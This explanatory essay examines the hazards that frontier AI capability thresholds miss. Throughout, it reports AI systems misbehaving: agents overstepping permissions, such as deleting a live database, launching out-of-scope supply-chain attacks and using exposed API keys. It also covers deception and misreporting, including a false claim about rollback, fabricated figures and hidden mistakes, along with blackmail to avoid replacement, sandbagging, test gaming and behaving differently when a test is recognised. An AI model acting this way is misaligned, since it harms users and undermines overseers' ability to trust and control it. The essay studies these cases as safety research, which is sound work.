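# Hazards that AI capability thresholds miss, and the safety arguments that could cover them

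## How capability thresholds work and what they assume

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability in one area of risk. When an AI model reaches it, the model's developer takes on extra safety duties. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, set these thresholds in frontier safety frameworks. In these published policies, a developer lists the dangerous abilities it will test for, sets a threshold for each, and commits to safeguards for models that reach it. The first frameworks came out in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds of some kind, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). Capability thresholds have become the usual kind, according to *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry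 body of AI developers.

A developer whose model falls below every threshold has to show relatively little else about its safety. This keeps the scheme workable but makes it rely heavily on the below-threshold result. A model may lack every listed ability and still tend to use the abilities it has in harmful ways. It may have several abilities that are each below a threshold but dangerous together. Software, tools and extra computation may raise it above a threshold it did not reach in testing, and small harms may add up over many uses. How far these possibilities undermine thresholds depends on what a below-threshold result establishes.

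### From a test result to a decision

The core rule of a framework is an if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, gives its general form in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): if a model has capability X, the developer must delay deployment, or even development, until risk mitigations Y are in place. In practice, the developer evaluates the model and, if the model has reached the threshold, adds the safeguards or stops.

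Karnofsky gives the example of a model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance (he suggests more than 10%) of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. This person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no relevant expertise. A developer may deploy such a model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get this advice from it. The developer must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model or even keep it.

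Developers can't directly test whether a model has this ability, because that would mean making and releasing weapons. Instead, they mostly give the model easier tests, such as questions in chemistry and biology. If it does badly on tasks strictly easier than the real one, they infer that it is some way below the threshold. They can also leave a buffer by acting when the tests suggest that the model is near the threshold, rather than waiting until it has clearly crossed it.

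OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three domains: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to do AI research. (In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document covering its duties under Californian and EU law.) In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that developers' policies also included persuasion, so developers choose which domains to track, and their choices have changed. OpenAI's framework uses two levels, High and Critical. As quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what the tools available in 2021 provide.

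The Critical threshold for cybersecurity has mattered most in 2026. A model crosses it if, without human guidance, it can find and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" against many well-defended critical systems in actual use. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the system's makers do not yet know about. A model also crosses the threshold if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI reported that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, restricted the model's network and tool access in testing, and monitored every use of Astra as an agent. In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), OpenAI concluded that the model did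 meet the Critical threshold.

Here the loop worked more or less as Karnofsky describes it, including the buffer, since OpenAI tightened its controls more than three weeks before it was sure. OpenAI was also changing the rules at the same time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% in computation.

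### A below-threshold finding is an inability argument

In industries such as nuclear power and aviation, developers and operators write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the objective, the arguments that the system meets it, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. The reader starts by presuming that the system is unsafe. In the paper's sketch of a safety case for an AI model, the developer has to show that the yearly chance of an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million.

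A framework is a policy for all of a company's models, while a safety case concerns one system in one setting. Developers have begun to use both. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it has introduced safety cases and weighs its protections against a model's capabilities and access.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments that a model is safe into four families and illustrates them with a robber and a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant and cannot walk (inability), because he is in jail (control), because he does not steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of a competent security service vouches for its safety (deference). A developer making an inability argument therefore claims that the model cannot do the harmful thing, even if it or its users try to. In the paper's strict version, this has to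 hold even if the developer removed every restriction and published the weights.

Such an argument starts with a red team, a group that plays the attacker and works out how the model or its users might bring about the unacceptable outcome. The red team then designs safe proxy tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the real plan. The developer shows that the model fails these tasks even after fine-tuning (further training on those tasks). The developer also has to show that fine-tuning reliably brings out what the model can do, that the model will stay incapable as people modify it, and that the red team was about as good at finding dangerous strategies as real users will be.

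A developer that finds its model below every threshold and releases it with ordinary safeguards is implicitly assuming that such a model cannot cause the severe harms the thresholds are meant to prevent. This is an inability argument. Buhl and colleagues give an example that breaks the claim that a system cannot cause serious harm into a series of capability limits, with evidence that the model crosses none of them. They add that a safety case requires more than checking the model against the framework. The developer must also explain why a system below the thresholds is safe enough to deploy in the way proposed, which even thorough testing cannot establish.

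OpenAI's August wording fits the same reading. The company acted without proof that Astra had the ability, because it could no longer rule it out and so its inability argument for cyber attack no longer held. Researchers had expected this to happen eventually. Clymer and colleagues rate capability tests as strong evidence for weak models but poorly suited to powerful ones, since a system that could do half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) extends the point to control arguments, which also depend on capabilities staying below some level.

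### Why developers draw the line at capability

Regulators and companies ultimately care about risk, but the main argument for basing thresholds on capability is that people can test it. An American aviation regulator can require that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight-hours because, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, aviation has long records and well-understood ways of failing, and AI has neither. The amount of computation used in training is easy to measure but is a poor guide to what a model can do. Koessler and colleagues place capability between risk and training computation, and recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, using estimates of risk to help set them. The Frontier Model Forum calls capability "an indirect proxy for risk" and an effective compromise. Its members are developers and have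 an interest in a test they can pass, but Koessler and colleagues, who work at a policy institute, reach a similar view.

Thresholds also avoid imposing expensive precautions on models that pose little risk. Developers need safeguards that withstand determined users, and security that keeps out serious thieves, only for models with dangerous capabilities. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment essay presents this as a compromise between people who expect such capabilities soon and people who expect them late or never. The second group can agree to it because they expect to do little more than run some tests. When he wrote the essay in 2024, even the best models seemed well below every proposed threshold. Astra is now over OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber attack, so the exemption no longer covers every frontier model. It still covers many weaker models, and stronger ones in domains where they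 remain below the threshold.

The last reason is that a threshold commits a company in advance. A company with a finished model and a launch date has a strong incentive to find the remaining risk acceptable. Koessler and colleagues make this point about limits on risk, but it applies to any threshold that a company sets before it sees the results. Setting thresholds early also helps with planning, since a security team that knows what a future model will require can start hiring sooner. But a company can change a voluntary threshold, and Karnofsky himself did not expect voluntary commitments to keep risk low for long without regulation behind them.

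Capability thresholds can also be too strict. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies tend to ask whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm and pay less attention to how likely that harm is. A model may have a dangerous ability that no malicious person can access, or one that society has already built defences against.

### What the threshold constrains

Koessler and colleagues define risk as the combination of the likelihood and the severity of harm, and they list things besides capability that affect it, among them the number of malicious users, their skill and willingness, and how well society has prepared. Splitting likelihood into three parts gives a formula that keeps these influences apart:

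Expected harm = Σ (opportunity × propensity × chance of success × severity), summed over all deployments.

A deployment here is a model at work in one setting over a stated period, with a given set of users, tools and permissions. Opportunity is the number of occasions in that deployment when the model, or a user working through it, could take a harmful action. Propensity is the share of those occasions on which the model goes ahead, either unprompted or at a user's request. The chance of success is the probability that such an attempt succeeds, counting only what the model adds to what would have happened anyway. Severity is the harm a successful attempt causes. If a deployment could cause several kinds of harm, the total is the sum of the separate products for each kind.

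A capability threshold constrains the last two factors. It specifies a class of very severe outcomes and limits the chance that a model below the threshold causes one. It doesn't limit opportunity, which depends on how many people use the model and what access they give it, or propensity, which depends largely on training and on what users ask for. Good capability tests deliberately exclude both. The evaluator gives the model the task, so the opportunity is certain, and fine-tunes it to attempt the task, so that a habit of refusing cannot hide an ability. The test then measures only how likely the model is to succeed when it makes a full attempt.

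A capability threshold works well for a model that is truly incapable, because if the chance of success is zero, the expected harm is zero whatever the other factors are. But thresholds are rarely set at zero. Suppose the threshold is a 10% chance of success, which is Karnofsky's figure. One model gives each would-be attacker a 5% chance of building the weapon, and twenty attackers get its full help, so the expected number of catastrophes is 20 × 0.05 = 1. A stronger model gives each attacker a 20% chance, but its developer admits only vetted users, two of whom turn out to be attackers, so the expected number is 2 × 0.20 = 0.4. The weaker model is more dangerous even though it falls below the threshold. A wide buffer makes this reversal less likely because it pushes the permitted chance of success well under 10%. But the width needed depends on the number of attempts, which a capability test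 does not measure.

Frameworks address opportunity and propensity in the "then" half of the commitment. Cutting off Astra's network access reduces opportunity, and training a model to refuse reduces propensity. But frameworks require these measures only once a model has reached or come close to a threshold.

### The four premises

A limit on the last two factors, applied one domain at a time, will keep the whole sum low if four things are true:

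1. Severe harm requires one of the listed capabilities.
2. Each domain can be judged alone.
3. Capability measured in testing bounds capability in use.
4. Risk can be judged one model and one event at a time.

Capability thresholds assume that a model needs particular dangerous abilities to cause severe harm. This assumption is reasonable where lack of expertise is what holds attackers back. Few people know how to make a biological weapon, fewer of them want to, and a model that cannot teach the skill does not change that. The assumption is weaker where a model could do serious damage with ordinary skills because someone has given it control of something important. The list of tracked capabilities also depends on what developers can measure. OpenAI says in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it tracks risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable",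 so a severe risk that nobody can measure well may be left off the list. Buhl and colleagues say that inability arguments, which claim a model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities, do not yet handle malfunctions and systemic risks well, because neither follows closely from a particular dangerous ability.

Judging domains separately is mainly a convenience. Biologists can write the biology tests and security specialists the cyber tests, and each group can set its own threshold. This gives the right answer if no route to severe harm combines abilities from two domains, or if every such route needs at least one ability above its threshold. The if-then form has no step for checking whether either condition holds. The method of Clymer and colleagues includes a similar check for a related problem. The developer first assesses each subsystem (for example, a model together with its monitor)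 alone, then considers what the subsystems could cause by interacting.

Developers and researchers have given the most attention to the gap between testing and use. Clymer and colleagues concede that a red team will probably not find the best scaffolding for a task, meaning the software that gives a model tools, memory or repeated attempts, so they ask for a margin of safety. Buhl and colleagues give an example of a margin that allows for a year of expected gains from scaffolding and prompting, and for further training with a tenth of the original computation, after which the developer must write a new safety case. Such margins depend on forecasts. Karnofsky doubts that anyone will ever fully rule out that a model has a given dangerous ability. OpenAI describes Astra's Critical ability as one it has "with the right tools and access", so the ability depends partly on the model's surroundings.

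The premise that harm comes from a single model in a single event lets an evaluator assess the largest potential harm and ignore smaller ones. This suits weapons of mass destruction, where one successful attack is a catastrophe. OpenAI builds the premise into its choice of domains by requiring that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, which excludes harm that arrives slowly and can be undone. Karnofsky acknowledges in his Carnegie Endowment essay that if-then commitments fit poorly with risks that build up over many smaller incidents, and suggests that people may handle those risks best by noticing the incidents and reacting. That division of labour is reasonable as long as someone can see the incidents as a group, but testing one model before its release doesn't make that possible.

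## Harmful tendencies in models below the thresholds

The assumption that a model needs a listed capability to cause severe harm is weakest when someone has already given the model the means to do damage and it sometimes uses them in ways nobody wanted.

### Ability, tendency and access

Training largely fixes a model's capability and its propensity (how often it acts in a certain way when it can), though instructions can shift both. Access is the set of tools, credentials, data and permissions the model has in a given deployment. The deployer sets this access and can often change it quickly without retraining the model.

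Access to a system can substitute for the skill needed to break into it. An outsider who wants to wipe a company's records has to find a flaw, break in and avoid detection, and a cyber threshold measures whether a model could do that work. An agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks through software tools, may already have the password, in which case it only needs to issue the command. In the formula for expected harm, access raises both the number of opportunities and the chance of success, even for a model of ordinary ability.

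In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was trying out a coding agent from the software company Replit when it deleted a live database. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The project was under a code freeze, so the agent should not have changed anything in the working system. The agent then told Lemkin that he could not roll back the deletion, but this was false, and he recovered the data by hand.

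Deleting a database takes a command that any junior programmer knows. A framework could hardly set a threshold for that ability, because nearly every useful coding model has it. The agent could do the damage because it had permission to write to the live system, and Replit responded without making the model less capable. The company began automatically separating development databases from production ones, which removes that access, and improved its rollback tools, which makes a deletion less severe. It also started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

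The agent claimed to have panicked, but this is poor evidence of the cause, because language models produce plausible explanations of their behaviour whether or not they are true. The agent may simply have made a mistake. The difference between a mistake and a bad tendency matters little for expected harm, since both make the model act harmfully more often, but it matters more for choosing a remedy.

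Errors of this kind and bad tendencies both differ from misuse, in which a person wants the harm and the model helps. In misaligned action, the model does something that neither its developer nor its user intended. OpenAI's account of Astra's safeguards treats misuse and misaligned action as separate pathways to severe cyber harm, and they call for different tests. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that evaluators can in principle assess misuse by being better than attackers at drawing out a model's abilities. For a model acting on its own, evaluators need to know what it tends to do in situations they have not thought of. Most of the biological and chemical thresholds concern the help a model gives to a malicious person, so a low score on them is almost no evidence about misaligned action.

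### Bad tendencies in models of modest ability

Researchers have deliberately produced such tendencies with little training data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding exchanges in which the assistant supplied code with security holes and did not mention them. Nothing in the data concerned ethics or AI's place in the world. They then asked the model a selected set of ordinary questions unrelated to code. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

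In a control experiment, the user in the training data asked for the same insecure code for a computer security class, and the broad misalignment disappeared. The model therefore seems to have generalised from the assistant's apparent bad intent in the original examples. The researchers also trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. That model gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present and looked normal otherwise, so an evaluator who did not know the phrase would have missed the misalignment.

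A later version of the work, published in *Nature* in January 2026, reported misaligned answers in as many as half of cases for some models. Other groups have reproduced the effect with different data. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reported misaligned answers up to 40% of the time from models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. A weaker effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Researchers at OpenAI also reproduced the effect and found that a few hundred examples of good behaviour were enough to reverse it.

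These results come from answers to questions, and a model that praises tyranny in conversation will not necessarily act on it when it has tools. Still, a small amount of further training changed what the models were inclined to do without giving them any new dangerous skill, so a capability test would have given much the same score before and after.

In *Agentic Misalignment* (Anthropic, June 2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues tested the actions of 16 models from several developers by placing them in simulated companies with control of an email account. In the best-known scenario, the model reads that an executive is about to replace it and is having an affair. Its assigned goal also conflicts with the company's new direction. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. With neither a threat of replacement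 nor a conflict of goals, the models almost never misbehaved. Direct instructions against such behavior lowered the rates, but not to zero.

Blackmail of this sort requires only the ability to read and write email. GPT-4.1 is the relevant case for thresholds because OpenAI had released it that April without a system card, the usual public report on a model's safety testing, saying that it was not a frontier model. But the scenario was highly artificial. The researchers put the incriminating fact and the threat side by side and removed most of the harmless options, and they said they had seen no such behaviour in real deployments. The 80% rate therefore can't be generalised to office work.

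OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, studied a wider range of situations in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, September 2025). They measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training data, OpenAI's o3 took covert actions 13% of the time and its smaller o4-mini 8.7%. OpenAI had judged both models below its High threshold in every domain it tracked. The researchers then trained the models to recall and reason about a short set of rules against covert action before acting, and the rates fell to 0.4% for o3 and 0.3% for o4-mini.

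### When a model recognises the test

Those low rates are hard to interpret, because the trained models also became more likely to write in their reasoning that they were being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In one experimental run, the share of such cases rose from 2% to 20.6%. When the researchers edited the models' reasoning to add or remove such remarks, covert actions became rarer if the reasoning treated the situation as a test and more common if it did not. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models behaving better because they thought they were being tested, though the researchers could not say how much.

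The blackmail experiment supports the same conclusion. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs where it said the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of runs where it said it was being evaluated. This is a correlation, since the researchers sorted the runs afterwards by what the model wrote. Still, the gap is large enough that a developer could measure a low rate of blackmail mostly because its test was unconvincing.

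Evaluation awareness is less of a problem for a capability test, where the evaluator tells the model to try as hard as it can and a pass proves that it has the ability. Finding no harmful behaviour in a test of tendencies proves much less. Barnett and Thiergart discuss honeypots, tests that give a model an apparent chance to do harm unobserved. A model that attempts the harm has shown a harmful tendency, but one that declines may be harmless, may have recognised the test, or may act differently in a situation that nobody tested. They concluded in 2024 that there was not yet even a theoretical method for verifying that a model's tendencies are safe, and results on evaluation awareness since then have made the difficulty worse.

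### What the 2026 models do

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested in simulation whether models working on a security task would carry out supply-chain attacks on internet targets outside the task's scope. Such attacks plant malicious code in software that other people rely on. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. AISI ran fewer tests on GPT-5.5, so that result is less certain.

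Along the way, Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra occasionally completed an attack. In some runs, Astra acknowledged in its reasoning that an action was out of scope, then gave a reason to proceed, such as that the action was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it (Eastern Eye, *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*).

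AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block this activity, and it says the main limit on its results is the models' awareness of the simulation. The figures also mix tendency with ability, because they count completed attacks. Suppose two models each start an unauthorised attack in 30% of runs. If one finishes a fifth of its attacks and the other nearly all, they will score about 6% and 29% despite having the same tendency. AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often than the earlier models, so its tendency is probably worse in this setting, but by less than the headline figures suggest.

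Sol's result is more relevant to thresholds because Sol was below OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at that level. AISI later tested both models on a hardened simulated company network, where Sol failed in every run and Astra succeeded in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Sol therefore completed unauthorised attacks on easier targets even though it could not break into a well-defended network. But Sol is still a strong model, so its behaviour is only indirect evidence about models far below the frontier.

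AISI also saw such behaviour outside a simulation. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, during 122 attempts at two of its cyber challenges, it found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet, some directed at real people and organisations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) identifies the models as Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, creating an account on the code-sharing site GitHub and trying to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to cooperate. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no real harm. According to a passage of AISI's paper quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, it is unclear how far the models recognised that they were dealing with real people.

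OpenAI's own measurements of Astra are more favourable. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol did. These results and AISI's can both be true, because ordinary coding tasks offer few reasons to attack anybody, whereas AISI based its tests partly on earlier incidents to put the model in situations where earlier models had gone wrong. Harmful tendencies depend on the situation, so a single figure for a model will mislead anyone who deploys it in a different one.

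Even a large test supports only a limited claim about rare events. If an agent takes no destructive action in n independent test sessions, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate of such actions is below about 3/n. (If the rate is p, the chance of n clean sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n.) With no failures in 54,000 tasks, the upper bound would be about 1 in 18,000. To show a rate below 1 in 100,000, a developer would need about 300,000 clean sessions. A popular coding agent may run far more sessions than that, many of them with write access to something valuable. The calculation also assumes that the test sessions resemble real ones and that the model behaves the same way in both. OpenAI revised the system card six days after publication to warn that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

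### A release stopped over tendencies

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of how the model behaved in internal tests. It was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and did not always tell users accurately what it had and had not done. It also did worse on what OpenAI calls scope authorisation. It would continue a task without asking for permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools or services when doing so could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

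None of the thresholds in OpenAI's three tracked domains covers honesty about completed work or respect for a user's limits. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with extra safeguards after placing it at Critical, the highest cyber threshold, but did not release GPT-6.1 Astra because its behaviour had regressed. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the newer model was better at completing complex tasks. A framework based only on capability would have put both models in the same category.

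Jain's explanation suggests why such regressions may recur. The model had become less prone to "model laziness", the habit of stopping before a task is finished. Users want an agent that pushes through obstacles, but permission boundaries are among those obstacles, so training that rewards persistence can make an agent both more useful and less restrained. It does not always do so, and by OpenAI's measures GPT-6 Astra improved on Sol in both respects. A capability score is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will be more or less restrained.

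The episode also counts in favour of existing practice, because OpenAI found the problem before release and gave up a launch over it. OpenAI had already said in August that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, according to a passage quoted in the newsletter thezvi. But Jain's quoted remarks include no figures, and outsiders can't tell what standard the model had to meet or how far it fell short. With a published capability threshold, they at least know what result should stop a release.

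### OpenAI's misalignment reports

On 16 September, shortly before it shelved the model, OpenAI published six reports of misaligned behaviour and a voluntary scheme for issuing more. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the scheme. The earliest case was from October 2025. Two of the reports concerned the summaries that a model writes to continue a long task. An unreleased model inserted instructions telling its later self to disregard its normal constraints, and OpenAI found 27 instances of such editing. During training, Sol altered summaries in ways that hid mistakes or misaligned behaviour from users.

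The other cases began with more routine tasks. One model, asked to find earnings figures, searched for exposed API keys (credentials that programs use to access online services) and used them without authorisation. When it still could not get the figures, it made them up and attributed them to the requested source. A second model had calculated an answer about the sizes of lakes. When the user asked for a source, it uploaded its own file to the internet so that it could cite it. In another case, models used a software repository as a message board. In the last, a group of agents shared files through a public website although the task allowed only local files. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes all six.

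Most of this took little skill. Models that would not count as dangerous under any framework can easily find an exposed key and upload a file. The harm was also small, as far as anyone has reported, but the same model would have caused more if the key had opened something more valuable.

OpenAI warned that the reports describe individual instances and should not be taken to show how often misalignment occurs, to cover every known case, or to reflect the full range of severity, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. Nobody outside the company knows how many sessions the cases came from, and company staff decide which ones to publish. OpenAI has acknowledged some earlier incidents only after other people made them public. The reports therefore show that these behaviours happen, in some cases during ordinary tasks, but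 not how often.

### Capability scores depend on tendencies

Capability and propensity are harder to separate in practice than their definitions suggest, because evaluators infer what a model can do from what it does. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Its June 2026 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated. Counting those runs as successes rather than failures raises the estimate.

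The highest value is more than twenty times the lowest. If a framework set a threshold at 40 hours, Sol would fall below it under one scoring rule and above it under the others. A run that exploits a flaw in the scoring does not show that the model could have done the task, so counting it as a success overstates the model's skill. But discounting it may hide a real and worrying ability to find such flaws. METR does not regard the figures as robust, and better scoring would not fully solve the problem, because how often the model cheats determines how much evidence there is of what it can do without cheating.

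A tendency to sandbag, or deliberately underperform on a test, could also keep a model below a threshold that it could pass. OpenAI reports in its system card that Astra could underperform without being caught when testers pushed it to evade its monitors. OpenAI did not report that Astra does this unprompted. Fine-tuning is the standard defence against sandbagging, but Barnett and Thiergart note that it requires examples of success, which people can't provide for attacks that no one has yet discovered.

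An inability argument therefore depends on an assumption about propensity, namely that the model was trying to succeed on the tests. This is fairly safe for weak models, since their failures look like incompetence and can be checked with fine-tuning. It is less safe for the strong models whose test results matter most.

### How much harm a weak model can do

Defenders of capability thresholds can accept all this and still argue that the harms are small. A model without dangerous abilities can delete a database or leak a file, but it cannot kill thousands of people, and frameworks exist to prevent catastrophes. Nothing in the record of below-threshold models contradicts them. Lemkin got his data back, and the supply-chain attacks completed so far in AISI's tests were simulated. Companies also tend to give more access to more competent models, because they have little reason to put an unreliable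 one in charge of anything critical.

How much a model with ordinary skill can destroy depends on what its credentials control, and for a payment system or a hospital's records that could be a great deal. People hand over credentials because it is convenient, and they often learn how reliable an agent is only afterwards. Replit's agent had write access to a live database before the company had separated that database from the one meant for experiments. But the argument from access applies only to existing systems that an agent can misoperate. Access doesn't give a weak model the means to make a pathogen, and the argument is weak where backups, permission limits and human review keep any single command from doing lasting damage.

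Another criticism is that the experiments exaggerate models' harmful tendencies, because researchers design scenarios in which misbehaviour is easy, tempting and visible, run them many times and report the worst results. The blackmail study is open to this criticism. AISI's live incidents arose during exercises in which the agent's task was to attack something, and a model doing a company's accounts has far less reason or opportunity to start a supply-chain attack.

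The six OpenAI reports partly answer the complaint, since a request for earnings figures is a very ordinary task. Artificial tests can also understate harmful tendencies. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use, as Claude Opus 4 seems to have done, and testers look mainly for failures they already know about. OpenAI wrote on its alignment blog in January 2026 that some failures appear only once a model meets the full range of real use. AISI similarly acknowledges that its own method may miss new kinds of failure because it draws on past incidents. These replies show that harmful tendencies exist outside contrived settings, but not how often they occur. Without that rate, nobody can say whether a particular below-threshold model is dangerous in a particular job.

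A developer can often make the optimistic view true by limiting what the model can reach. An agent that has no write credentials for the live database and cannot get them will not delete it, whatever its tendencies. The argument that this deployment is safe rests on the agent's permissions, and showing that the model is below every capability threshold adds little to it.

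## Combinations of capabilities that are each below a threshold

Capability thresholds also rely on the assumption that evaluators can judge each domain separately. But some harmful projects need several skills, and a model may be fairly good at all of them without being very good at any.

Abilities can combine within a single model or across several models that each do a different part of the work. A person can also use a general model, such as a chatbot, to help run a specialised tool, such as a biological design program. A developer that tests only its own model can find the combinations within that model, but it will miss what other people's models and tools add.

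### A project with three stages

Suppose an attacker wants to damage a factory. He has to trick an employee into giving up a login, get from the office network into the computers that run the machinery, and then operate the machinery so that it breaks. All three stages must succeed. Suppose also that a framework sets its threshold for each skill at a 0.5 chance of success. If the stages are independent, meaning that success at one does not change the odds at another, the chance of completing the project is the product of the three:

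P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃

The table compares three models under this assumption and under two others.

| Model | Chance at each stage | Crosses a threshold? | Stages independent | Stages fully dependent | Accomplices do stages 2 and 3 (0.9 each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | No | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.081 |
| Middling | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | No | 0.064 | 0.4 | 0.324 |
| Specialist | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | Yes | 0.009 | 0.1 | 0.729 |

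If the stages are independent, the middling model is about seven times as likely to complete the project as the specialist, even though only the specialist crosses a threshold. The middling model is also 64 times as likely to complete it as the weak model, although it is only four times as likely to succeed at each stage. A framework with a separate threshold for each skill would put the weak and middling models in the same category and apply its extra safeguards only to the specialist.

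In practice the stages may not be independent, because the same careful user may work on all of them or information from one stage may help with the next. In the extreme case, anyone who succeeds at the hardest stage also succeeds at the others, so the whole project's chance of success equals the chance at the hardest stage. The middling model's chance of success then rises from 0.064 to 0.4, although it is four times as dangerous as the specialist rather than seven. Evaluators who multiply stage results will therefore underestimate the danger if success at one stage tends to go with success at another.

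The calculation also assumes that the attacker has no other source for the missing skills. If he has accomplices who can handle the second and third stages, he needs the model only for the first, and the specialist becomes more than twice as dangerous as the middling model. In that case, a threshold on a model's best single skill ranks the two models correctly. Such a threshold works much better against an organised group with one gap in its expertise than against a lone novice, who depends on the model at every stage.

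In the factory example, there may be no team responsible for the whole chain. OpenAI's framework has a threshold for cybersecurity but none for persuasion, so no threshold would apply to the model's skill at tricking the employee.

### A simulated attack on a company network

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a test of this kind of chain within cybersecurity. The test, called The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The attacker has to explore the network, steal credentials, move between machines and finally extract data from a protected database. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best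 model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model would need to succeed about 96% of the time at each step (0.3^(1/32)) to finish all of them 30% of the time. A model with a 40% chance at each step would almost never finish, so the danger from combining middling skills is mostly limited to projects with few steps.

The 96% figure also depends on how finely the designers divided the attack. The 32 steps fall into nine milestones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), and the same three finishes imply a success rate of about 87% per milestone. A threshold for success at "a stage" therefore means little without a definition of a stage.

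The steps also don't seem to be equally hard. If they were, and if each run ended at its first failure, a model with a 96% chance of success on each step would average about 18 steps, but Mythos Preview averaged 22. Under the same assumptions, a model that averaged 16 steps, as Opus 4.6 did, would have finished about one run in five, but Opus 4.6 never finished. Both results would make sense if a few late steps were much harder than the rest and most runs got stuck there. With so few runs, though, either gap could be due to chance.

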